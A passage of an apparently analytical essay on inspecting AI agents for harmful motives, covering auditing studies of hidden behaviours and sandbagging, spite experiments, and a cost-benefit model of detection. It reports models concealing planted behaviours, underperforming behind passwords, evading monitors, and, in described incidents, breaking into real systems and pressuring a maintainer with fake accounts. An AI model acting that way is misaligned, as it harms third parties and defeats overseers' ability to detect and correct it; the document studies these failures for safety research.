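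Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead when a technology is hard to inspect safely, but they acknowledge that states could then respond only after a violation had done damage. This approach would help little against a harm-seeker that wants to make a single devastating attack.

### Who takes the first risk

The order in which agents reveal themselves matters as much as what they reveal. Suppose A is a harm-seeker and B is harmless. Inspections always identify an agent's type correctly, but they also reveal the agent's weaknesses to the inspector.

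| Arrangement | Who takes the first risk | What happens to B |
|---|---|---|
| B inspects A | A | B gets a warning and reveals nothing |
| A inspects B | B | A learns B's weaknesses and B learns nothing |
| They take turns, A first | A | B gets a warning and can stop before its own turn |
| They exchange code at the same time | Both | B gets a warning, but A already knows its weaknesses |
| A third party inspects both | Both, by trusting the inspector | B gets a warning and A learns nothing, if the inspector is honest |
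| Copies meet in a secure box | Neither, if the box works | B gets a warning and A learns nothing |

One-way inspection works best when the potential target knows which side poses the danger. For example, Alice can inspect Bobble's AI before trusting it with her money. Two similar agents would each want the other to be inspected first. If one agent in ten is a harm-seeker, a harmless agent that goes first has a 10 per cent chance of showing its weaknesses to one. A harmless agent that goes second can avoid this risk because it has already inspected the other. The agent with fewer weaknesses could go first, perhaps in return for better terms, but the agents would have to reveal something about their weaknesses to compare them.

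When two agents exchange code at the same time, neither can stop after a bad result, even though the exchange looks fair. A third-party inspector solves that problem but introduces new risks. *Conditional Recall* points out that mediators may have interests of their own. An inspector that serves a hundred agents also holds information about all their weaknesses, which somebody could steal.

A secure box requires less trust. If it fails by accident 5 per cent of the time and one agent in ten is a harm-seeker, a harmless agent has only a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing its weaknesses to a harm-seeker in each exchange. But a harm-seeker has a reason to make the box fail, so the box has to withstand the most capable agent that anyone puts in it.

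## Whether harmful motives can be read from a model today

A secure tool that reported an agent's spite weight would have to find that weight in a neural network. In the closest experiments, researchers plant a different trait in a language model, such as a political bias or a habit of underperforming, and count how often inspectors find it. Other researchers have looked inside a model for the source of its generous choices, or tested whether models will accept a loss to hurt a rival.

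### Finding a planted behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. Many then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. A weaker method gave the models evasive answers to copy, and a stronger one also penalised confessions.

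Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as investigator. In each run, it talked to a model, used any extra tool it had, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

The best tool was a black-box one, which raised this to 58.0 per cent. A helper model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format. Without the helper, the technique did no better than conversation. In two thirds of the runs where it was available, the investigator never used it.

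White-box tools did less well. Some split a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that people can often interpret. Others push the activity in a chosen direction or translate it into words. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference to the success rate. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

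If this also holds for harmful motives, an inspector currently gains little from having another agent's weights, and an agent could take the most effective tests without handing over its weights. The number of questions would still need a limit, as it does with the secure box.

One of the 14 behaviours has the same structure as group-specific spite, though its content is harmless. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and treated everyone else normally. Talking to the model rarely revealed this, and no white-box tool helped. But when the investigator made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training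 against confession. The same technique might show which group an agent has learned to be hostile to, or which kind of wrong it has learned to avenge.

None of the 14 behaviours is a wish to harm. The closest are withholding information from users who might hurt animals, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and writing reward functions that an AI system could cheat. The success rates are therefore only a loose guide to how often an inspector would find spite.

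Spite might be easier to find, because the inspector would know what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators often had good evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. In one case, a tool picked out features related to programming contest formats, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered that the model cheated on coding tests. But they also warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that develops more diffusely.

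### When harmless models look suspicious

An inspector also has to clear harmless agents. AuditBench can't show how often an inspector would wrongly accuse one, because every model in it had a hidden behaviour. One of its results suggests that false accusations are a risk, though. When the investigator used a tool that pushed models towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

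*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on sandbagging, which means hiding one's true abilities during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, led the exercise, and an opposing "red team" trained five models. Two did worse on some tests unless a password appeared in the question, while the other three performed normally. The red team could give any of the five distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, so the harmless models could also be made to look guilty.

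A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models. It identified one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

Black-box methods failed partly because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model's answers, and partly because the harmless models had odd habits that looked suspicious. The blue team also used probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives.

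In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer could bring a sandbagger up to full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

Taylor and colleagues say that one team and a handful of models can't give reliable error rates. The red team also trained its models directly to fool inspectors, and a harm-seeker that arose by accident would not have had that training. The blue team did better in an earlier trial with simpler models, although it missed a sandbagger then too.

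A model that shows an ability after training on one demonstration almost certainly had it already. This test has no obvious equivalent for motives, because training on an example of spite may itself teach the model to act spitefully. The experiment in which training on insecure code led to malicious advice shows how far narrow training can change a model's behaviour.

### Generosity inside a model

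Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, came closer to reading a preference from a model's internals. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the Dictator Game, where one player divides 100 units of money with an anonymous recipient who has no say. They worked in four steps:

1. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, which told the model to act as a generous or a selfish decision-maker. The model gave away 49.1 per cent on average when playing the generous part and 22.1 per cent when playing the selfish one. With neither instruction it gave 46.4 per cent.
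2. They compared the model's internal activity in the two conditions and picked out the 2,048 features most strongly associated with the difference, about one in 4,000 of all its features.
3. They kept the generous prompt but replaced the values of some features with those from the selfish condition. Replacing 328 features that are relatively active in multistep reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing an equal number of the other candidates, chosen at random, reduced it by 0.6.
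4. They combined the differences into a single direction and pushed the model along it in other games, without telling it to play a part. In the Trust Game, an investor sends money to someone who may or may not return a share. The model invested 16.4 per cent of its money normally, 43.2 per cent when pushed towards generosity and 2.8 per cent when pushed towards selfishness.

Pushing the model either way hardly changed its answers to three reasoning puzzles, so the effect wasn't a general shift in the numbers it gave. Zhang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a model's treatment of others depends on internal patterns that people can find and change.

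A selfish persona can't serve as a test for spite, because selfish and spiteful agents both keep all the money in the Dictator Game. The selfish agent wants more for itself, and the spiteful agent also wants the recipient to have less. To separate them, an experiment would have to let the agent pay to reduce the recipient's money. If each unit it paid destroyed five of the recipient's, a selfish agent would refuse, and a spiteful agent would accept if it valued each unit the recipient lost at more than a fifth of a unit of its own.

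The direction from selfishness to generosity also doesn't separate spite from kindness. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Pushing the model towards generosity raised the smallest offer it would accept, so it was more willing to lose money when that also left a stingy partner with nothing. An inspector who treated a low score along this direction as a sign of spite could therefore mistake an agent that punishes unfairness at its own expense for an especially kind one.

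Another difficulty is that the model was playing a part, so the features may represent how a selfish character behaves. If so, they might be just as active when a model writes dialogue for a miser. An inspector would need to find signs of spite in a model that nobody had asked to act spitefully, then show that changing them changes what the model will give up to hurt somebody.

Hostile words are also poor evidence of a harmful motive. Zhang and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of the features they classified as emotional promoted negative words such as "hate" and "sad". Yet changing the emotional features had little effect on how much the model gave. An inspector who saw them active during a stingy decision could easily mistake them for its cause.

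Features related to misconduct may be a better starting point. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miles Wang and others that links "persona features" to the broad misalignment that can follow narrow training. Models misaligned in this way may give malicious advice, which is closer to spite than refusing to share is. But an inspector would still have to find out whether the model wants anyone to suffer or is only giving the kind of answer a malicious character would give.

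### Paying to lower a rival's score

Ramamoorthy and colleagues let models give up points to lower a peer's score, an option the Dictator Game lacks. In one version of their points game, a model could take 5 points and give its peer 7, or take 4 and give its peer 2. Two other options lowered both scores further while keeping the model 2 points ahead.

A self-interested model would take the 5 points. A model with a spite weight between one fifth and 1 would take the 4 points. A model with a weight above 1 would choose whichever option lowered both scores the most, because it would value each point its peer lost more than each point it lost itself. As in the earlier version, a model that only wanted to win might also give up the point.

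Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 took the 4 points at every turn, including the first, before the experimenters had told them who was ahead, so they weren't reacting to falling behind. But the instructions had already presented the game as an evaluation, which may have been enough to make them compete. Mistral Small reliably chose the same option and explained it in terms of fairness. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Mistral Small as cooperative. They suggest that ethical language masked competition in the other two models, which had also given ethical reasons, but the choice alone doesn't support either interpretation.

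In another version of the game, Llama 4 Maverick switched to options that imposed large penalties on its peer, even when doing so left Llama worse off. This is better evidence of spite than a preference for finishing 2 points ahead, although a model with a strong enough preference for being ahead might also accept a loss to widen its lead.

The researchers also gave the models questionnaires about envy. In response to the statement that it is hard to bear another model being more intelligent, Gemini 2.0 Flash called the rival's success infuriating and wrote that it must find weaknesses to exploit. Ramamoorthy and colleagues caution that a model may report emotions it doesn't have or give the answer people seem to want, so an inspector shouldn't rely on apparent confessions of hostile intent like this one, or on denials.

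The most striking choice came from a Qwen model that began cooperatively. It responded to the peer's aggressive move by giving up four points to reduce the peer's score.

### Spite, deterrence and copied habit

Qwen may have wanted the peer to suffer for its move. It may have been trying to deter another such move, but the game ended there, so this makes sense only if Qwen expected more rounds. Or it may have imitated how people in its training data respond to being treated badly. Only the first explanation would make it a harm-seeker.

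For future tests of spite, Macé and colleagues suggest automatically testing rival explanations of an agent's behavior and questioning the reasoning behind its punishments. They also cite a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found evidence that people don't consciously consider deterrence when deciding how to take revenge. A model that imitates people may not consider it either. People also tend to overestimate how much one side in a negotiation must lose for the other to gain, and a model might copy the harsh choices that result.

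An inspector could try to separate the explanations by changing the situation and seeing whether the punishment continues. The definitions suggest the following results.

| Change to the situation | An agent that punishes to deter | A vengeful agent | An agent that copies a human habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will learn of the punishment, and the two agents will never meet again | Stops | Continues | May continue |
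| The wrongdoer can prove that it will never offend again | Stops, unless others are watching | Continues | May stop if people usually would |
| The inspector describes the same payoffs in abstract terms | Continues | Continues | May stop |
| The agent can pay for a chance to harm the wrongdoer later | Refuses, unless this also deters | May accept | Probably ignores it |

The top row looks like the clearest test, but it can fail when agents can read one another's programs. A threat deters an agent that can read the program behind it only if that program will carry out the threat even when punishing no longer brings any benefit. An agent designed to deter such readers might therefore punish in secret and look vengeful. The distinction between habit and vengeance can also be unclear. An agent that has copied human revenge so thoroughly that it makes plans and gives things up to get it has acquired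 the motive as well as the behaviour.

An inspector might look for harmful motives by having a model play games with a known final round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. In a ten-round game, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not have reasoned that it could defect in the last round without retaliation. A partner couldn't have told from the first nine rounds which model would exploit it in the tenth.

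Claude Opus 4.6 also cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and less than 5 per cent of the time after the opponent defected. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma sacrifices nothing in the current round, so this pattern doesn't show that the model is vengeful. A test for spite should let the model pay to punish its opponent in the last round, when a selfish player would keep its money.

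### Harmful conduct without a harmful motive

The most detailed investigation of motives behind real damage is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its own Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a secret piece of data on a simulated network. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

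In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. An observer who saw only these actions might think Mythos 5 wanted to attack strangers.

Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with changes to find out what the models' behavior depended on. The last row below is about an unreleased research model from another of the incidents.

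| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger hints that the systems were real | At one point, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said so rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but its actions hardly changed |
| A plain statement that a server was on the public internet | Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route |
| A reminder of the permitted targets just before the next action | Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays |
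| The same reminder three turns earlier | Mythos 5 stopped in 40 per cent |
| Permission to end an impossible task without penalty | The research model gave up in every replay, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone |

A harm-seeker would have no reason to stop on learning that its victims were real, or to give up a task that offered more chances to attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to evade oversight in the four incidents. The replays are evidence against a harmful motive but don't rule it out, because a careful harm-seeker that suspected a test might have stopped at the same points to appear harmless.

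Access to the models' internals added little. Anthropic wanted to know whether Mythos 5 believed its repeated claims that its surroundings were a simulation. In 19 per cent of the 234 actions that mentioned a simulation, a tool that translates internal activity into words produced a sign that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false output, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. Anthropic built the model and had complete access to it, but still couldn't establish what it believed about a simple factual question. A lasting wish to harm would probably be harder to establish.

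A model's written reasoning could mislead an inspector. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasons for thinking that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic's finding of no concealment doesn't cover a separate test in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

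In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

An agent with a spite weight of zero can still knowingly cause harm. If it cares only about finishing its task, it will accept any amount of damage to others. To identify a harm-seeker, an inspector would need to see the agent cause harm that didn't help with the task, or give up some success at the task to cause more harm.

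### Whether a test works on the next model

A test that worked on one model might fail on another. All the main AuditBench models started from the same version of Llama, yet the investigator's average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group to 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The hardest models were trained on example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group most resembles future models, and advise developers to test any auditing tool on many kinds of model.

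The altruism features come from a single small model, and both sandbaggers in Taylor and colleagues' main exercise came from one base model. An inspector would have to find the relevant features or train new probes before using either method on an unfamiliar agent.

An inspector also can't assume that a new version will behave like the old one. In Affonso's tests, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano. Google's rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. Low cooperation isn't the same as spite, but changes this large are a good reason to repeat an inspection after every update.

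An inspector calibrating a test for spite on a new model would ideally have copies known to be spiteful and copies known to be harmless. The model's developer could train both kinds, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their hidden behaviours. A potential target meeting an unfamiliar agent would usually have neither the copies nor the weights needed to make them, so it would need help from the developer, whom it might distrust.

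## How accurate inspection must be to repay its costs

Alice's inspections of Bobble's AI never made a mistake. Real inspections miss some harm-seekers and accuse some harmless agents, so their worth depends on how often they do each and on how much each mistake costs. Suppose a target would deal with every agent if it couldn't inspect any. The average net value of inspecting one agent is then

*qdL* − (1 − *q*)*fW* − *q*(1 − *d*)*E* − *c*.

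- *q* is the share of agents that are harm-seekers.
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of harm-seekers that the inspection flags after any mimicry.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless agents that it flags.
- *L* is the loss that the target averts by acting against a harm-seeker.
- *W* is the cost of acting against a harmless agent.
- *E* is the exposure cost for each harm-seeker that passes, meaning the extra damage it does with what it learned about the target.
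- *c* is the price of the inspection.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI agents, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose 1 per cent of agents are harm-seekers, and inspection flags 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of harmless agents. Let *L* be 1,000, *W* 20, *E* 300 and *c* 1. Catching harm-seekers is then worth 8 per inspection. Subtracting 0.99 for false alarms, 0.6 for exposure and 1 for the inspection itself leaves a net benefit of 5.41.

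| Case | Net value per inspection |
|---|---|
| Starting figures | +5.41 |
| Mimicry cuts detection to 30 per cent | −1.09 |
| Every harm-seeker exploits what it reads, including those the inspection flags | +3.01 |
| The target attacks the agents it flags, and *W* is 500 | −18.35 |

With the other figures unchanged, inspection breaks even at a detection rate of about 38 per cent. That is a modest standard, but today's tools don't clearly meet it. The AuditBench investigator fell just short of that rate using conversation alone and exceeded it with its best tool, but it was looking for planted behaviours rather than spite.

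The third case applies when a harm-seeker reads the target before the target can stop it, as in a simultaneous exchange of code. Inspection then breaks even at a detection rate of about 50 per cent. It also becomes much more sensitive to exposure. At 80 per cent detection, inspection is worthwhile up to an *E* of about 3,000 if only the harm-seekers that pass can exploit what they read, but only up to about 600 if all of them can.

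### Why most alarms are false

Even in the favourable starting case, only about 14 per cent of flagged agents are harm-seekers. Among 10,000 agents, the inspection flags 80 of the 100 harm-seekers and 495 of the 9,900 harmless agents.

People tend to overlook how much a condition's rarity affects what a positive test means. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test is right 99 per cent of the time for both the sick and the healthy, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is a standard treatment of this mistake in computer security.

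Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting its detection rate to 70 per cent would lower that share only to 58 per cent. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead would lower it to about 2 per cent, and Axelsson expects that everyone would then ignore the alarm.

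Screening people for hostile motives has the same problem. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002) gives the example of an agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. If the agency sets the test to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 people fail, nearly all of them innocent. It can reduce the number of innocent people who fail to about 40, but then it catches only 2 spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the full report of the committee Fienberg chaired, found that the share of spies among those tested mattered far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold for failing it.

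The right threshold depends on what the target does to agents that fail. Suppose an inspection of AI agents had the same two settings as Fienberg's polygraph, 1 per cent of the agents were harm-seekers, and the other figures were as before. If the target only refuses to deal with agents that fail, the suspicious setting is worth +3.23 and the lenient one −1.48. If the target attacks them, the suspicious setting is worth −72.80 and the lenient one −3.38, so the target should use neither.

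Passing an inspection can also be misleading. At the starting figures, a pass lowers the chance that an agent is a harm-seeker from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, but only to about 0.7 per cent if mimicry has cut detection to 30 per cent. The National Research Council found a widespread belief among security officials that passing a polygraph clears someone of suspicion, and warned that agencies might relax their other precautions as a result. A target that relaxed its precautions in this way would lose more to each harm-seeker that passed, and would have to include the extra loss in *E*.

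### How much certainty each response needs

A target should act on a flag only if the chance that the agent is a harm-seeker is above *W*/(*L* + *W*). At the starting figures, this threshold is 2 per cent for a refusal to deal, so a 14 per cent chance is enough to justify refusing. For an attack with *W* at 500, the threshold is 33 per cent.

A harm-seeker may still be able to attack a target that refuses to deal with it, so the table below adds a case where refusal prevents only half the loss. It also adds a form of containment that prevents 90 per cent of the loss, but makes a harmless agent and its partners lose three times as much as a refusal would.

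| Response to a flag | *L* | *W* | Chance of harm-seeking needed to act | Net value per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion, fully effective | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | +5.41 |
| Exclusion, half effective | 500 | 20 | 4% | +1.41 |
| Containment | 900 | 60 | 6% | +2.63 |
| Pre-emption | 1,000 | 500 | 33% | −18.35 |

Exclusion is the best response if it works, but containment is better when exclusion only half works, even though containment does more harm to agents that have done nothing wrong. Exclusion is also the response most vulnerable to exposure, because a harm-seeker that the target turns away keeps whatever it has learned. If every harm-seeker can exploit what it reads, half-effective exclusion is worth −0.99.

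At 80 per cent detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1.3 per cent, rather than 5, for pre-emption to repay its costs. In the UK AISI exercise on sandbagging, inspectors wrongly flagged all three harmless models, so the exercise provides no evidence that they can meet that standard.

The target can wait for more evidence after the first alarm before choosing its final response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that when hackers are rare, even a good detection system may be wrong about most of the users it flags. Acting on every alarm is then expensive, while ignoring them all makes the system useless, so the paper proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond. Containing a suspected AI agent could similarly give the target time to look for better evidence while limiting the damage.

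### How common harm-seekers might be

A target can decide whether to inspect without knowing *q*, the share of agents that are harm-seekers, exactly. At the starting figures, inspection is the best choice for any estimate between about 0.27 per cent (1 agent in 370) and about 6.5 per cent. Below that range, the target does better to trust every agent. Above it, the target does better to refuse every agent, because it loses 20 for each harmless one but lets no harm-seeker through and exposes nothing.

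Mimicry narrows the range in which inspection is the best choice, and can eliminate it. If inspection detects only 30 per cent of harm-seekers, it is never the best choice at these costs. Trusting every agent is better when harm-seekers are rare, because inspection catches too few of them to justify its cost, and refusing every agent is better when they are more common.

The best evidence on how common spite is comes from experiments on people, and the results vary greatly with the experiment's design. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, ran auctions with 48 students in which the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. The students learned the highest bid so far before making their final bids, and they could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price. So someone who didn't want to win could bid just below the leader and raise the leader's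 price, at no cost and without the leader knowing.

Of the 45 students who had this chance, 5 did the most harm they could every time and 6 never did any. Thirteen did the maximum harm at least half the time. About 73 per cent showed no significant trend in spitefulness over the session, which suggests a lasting trait. Revenge can't easily explain the results, because the students couldn't tell whether anyone had harmed them.

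Fewer people choose spite when they must give something up to harm others and could help them instead. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) let 346 people give up as many as 10 points to raise or lower a partner's score by three times that amount. Only 8.4 per cent lowered it, although some participants had read that earlier players did so. From previous work, they had expected between 10 and 40 per cent, but warned that the rate might be lower because many earlier experiments let people harm others without giving anything up, or offered only a choice between spite and doing nothing.

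The two experiments' results may differ partly because they define spite differently. Harming someone without giving anything up requires only a spite weight above zero, while giving up one point to destroy three requires a weight above one third. Spite also depends on the target. In Romanowich, Wilson and colleagues' *A behavioral measure for spite*, more than half of participants made at least one spiteful choice towards a person they disliked, though the rewards they gave up were only hypothetical.

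*q* has to be the share of agents that would do the amount of damage in *L*, so *q* is usually smaller when *L* is larger. The 8 per cent figure comes from experiments in which people took small sums from strangers, and few of them would have carried out an attack that cost somebody 1,000 times the price of an inspection. Putting 8 per cent into the formula therefore doesn't show that targets should refuse every AI agent. For very serious betrayals the share can be tiny. The National Research Council counts one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, though others may have escaped notice.

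Human rates are also a poor guide to AI because developers can change the rate in their models through training. Macé and colleagues left open the possibility of studying spite in AI with interpretability tools, if suitable ones became available. *The Pain Axis* (2026) provides a little evidence on destructive choices. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters chose between two buttons, and it never chose to delete a user's photos or another model's weights when it could do nothing instead. When the researchers pushed its internal activity in a direction associated with pain, it deleted the photos 75 per cent of the time and the weights 58 per cent of the time. When they pushed it in a random direction, the rates were 13 and 21 per cent.

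This probably isn't spite, since the same push made the model delete its own weights 75 per cent of the time. But it means a count of harmful choices under ordinary conditions could put *q* at zero for a model that becomes destructive in an unusual state. A target needs a *q* that covers the conditions its partners will meet.

### Copies and repeated checks

If an attack needs stronger evidence, a second inspection of each flagged agent can supply it. Suppose the second inspection has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent. Both inspections will flag 64 per cent of harm-seekers but only 0.25 per cent of harmless agents. About 72 per cent of the agents flagged by both are then harm-seekers, and requiring both flags before attacking raises the value of the policy from −18.35 to about +3.

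That improvement depends almost entirely on the two inspections making independent errors. If more than about 17 per cent of the harmless agents that fail the first inspection also fail the second, attacking is a losing policy again. An odd but harmless habit could easily cause that many repeat failures, because it would still be present at the second inspection.

Missed harm-seekers cause a similar problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a model from reliability engineering for AI auditors that share components such as a base model, training data or tools. Suppose γ is the chance that something they share makes all of them miss a fault, and *r* is the chance that each one otherwise misses it independently. The chance that *k* auditors all miss it is

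γ + (1 − γ)*r*<sup>*k*</sup>.

If γ is 15 per cent and *r* is 6 per cent, one inspector misses about 20 per cent of harm-seekers and two miss 15.3 per cent. Adding more inspectors cannot bring the miss rate below 15 per cent. Two fully independent inspectors with the same individual miss rate would together miss only 4 per cent. At the starting figures, each extra percentage point of detection is worth 0.13, so a second inspector that shares the first one's blind spot adds about 0.6, which is less than its cost of 1. An independent one adds about 2.1, before subtracting the cost of any extra false alarms.

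The danger is greatest when the inspector is a copy of the agent it inspects, or a model from the same family. Copies have the same weights, so they are likely to miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that even inspectors with nothing in common may fail on the same hard cases. They cite an experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

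Inspectors from different companies are less independent than they seem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine language models from seven families judged the logical relationship between pairs of sentences. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

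*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency on a much larger scale. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Neither experiment tested judgements about motives, but they give a target good reason to measure how often its inspectors make mistakes on the same cases before it treats their verdicts as independent.

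Correlated false alarms can also make *W* much larger than it seems to any one target. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but every target could similarly refuse a harmless AI agent with an unlucky quirk.

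The agents under inspection may be copies too. If a target deals with 1,000 unrelated agents, about two harm-seekers will pass on the starting figures. If the 1,000 agents are copies of one model, there is usually no harm-seeker among them, but there is a 0.2 per cent chance that the model is a harm-seeker and all 1,000 copies pass. The average number that pass is the same, but 1,000 harm-seekers acting at once may do far more than 500 times the damage of two. But one inspection can cover every copy, so the target can justify making it much more thorough.

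### Catastrophes, guesses and moving thresholds

The formula is least reliable when the possible loss is very large. Suppose only 1 agent in 100,000 is a harm-seeker, but attacking it first would avert a loss of 10 million. With *W* at 500 and the same error rates, attacking every flagged agent has a net value of about +54, even though it means attacking about 6,250 harmless agents for each harm-seeker. If the true share, *q*, is 1 in a million, the net value falls to about −18. Nobody can estimate *q* well enough to tell these cases apart. Attacking thousands of harmless agents would probably also provoke retaliation, which would raise *W* above 500.

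Averages also hide the risk of ruin. If 1 per cent of agents are harm-seekers and any one that passes can destroy the target, a target that deals with 100 unrelated agents without inspecting them has a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed. Inspection that detects 80 per cent of harm-seekers reduces this to 18 per cent, a large improvement but still intolerable. To get below 1 per cent, the target would need a detection rate of about 99 per cent, or protection that works even against the harm-seekers that inspection misses.

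The National Research Council advised against deciding polygraph screening policy by comparing costs and benefits numerically. It judged the evidence for many inputs too weak and saw no scientific basis for putting some of the costs and benefits on one scale. The same objections apply to inspecting AI agents, for which there is even less evidence, and they are strongest against precise totals such as +5.41. The break-even points are more useful because a target can often tell which side of one it is on without knowing the exact figure.

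A target can't easily learn *q* from its own alarms, either. Among 10,000 agents, the starting figures produce 575 flags. The target would see the same number if there were no harm-seekers and the false-alarm rate were 5.75 per cent instead of 5. To learn *q*, it would have to investigate a sample of flagged agents thoroughly enough to establish which are harm-seekers.

Finally, *d* and *f* won't stay fixed if harm-seekers can learn where the threshold is. Suppose half of those that inspection would have caught learn to keep their warning signs just below the threshold. Detection falls from 80 to 40 per cent, and the net value from 5.41 to 0.21. The target could restore 80 per cent detection by setting a lower threshold, but if that raised false alarms to 16 per cent, inspection would be worth only 3.23. Harm-seekers can undo the gain in detection each time, but the extra false alarms remain,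 so if half of those that would now be caught adapted again, inspection would be worth −1.97.

Adversaries can also exploit false alarms. Axelsson cites old advice that an intruder should try to get past a burglar alarm during normal operation, when guards used to false alarms will be slower to react. A harm-seeker could likewise take advantage of a target that has stopped investigating its flags.

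Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to evade, and the National Research Council thought some uncertainty about it would probably strengthen deterrence. But then harmless agents with unusual habits couldn't tell whether they would pass, which would give them another reason to refuse inspection.

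## What targets can do with a warning, and how harm-seekers respond

A target that correctly identifies a harm-seeker still has to exclude it, contain it or attack it first. Each response needs a different kind of power, and a harm-seeker that foresees the response may change its plans.

### Exclusion

Exclusion takes the least force, because anyone can decline a deal. But it protects a target only if the harm-seeker needs the target's cooperation, as Bobble's AI needed access to Alice's bank account. To protect everybody, all the harm-seeker's possible partners must refuse to deal with it. If ten possible partners each independently have a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is only 35 per cent. The harm-seeker can also offer unusually good terms to whoever breaks the boycott.

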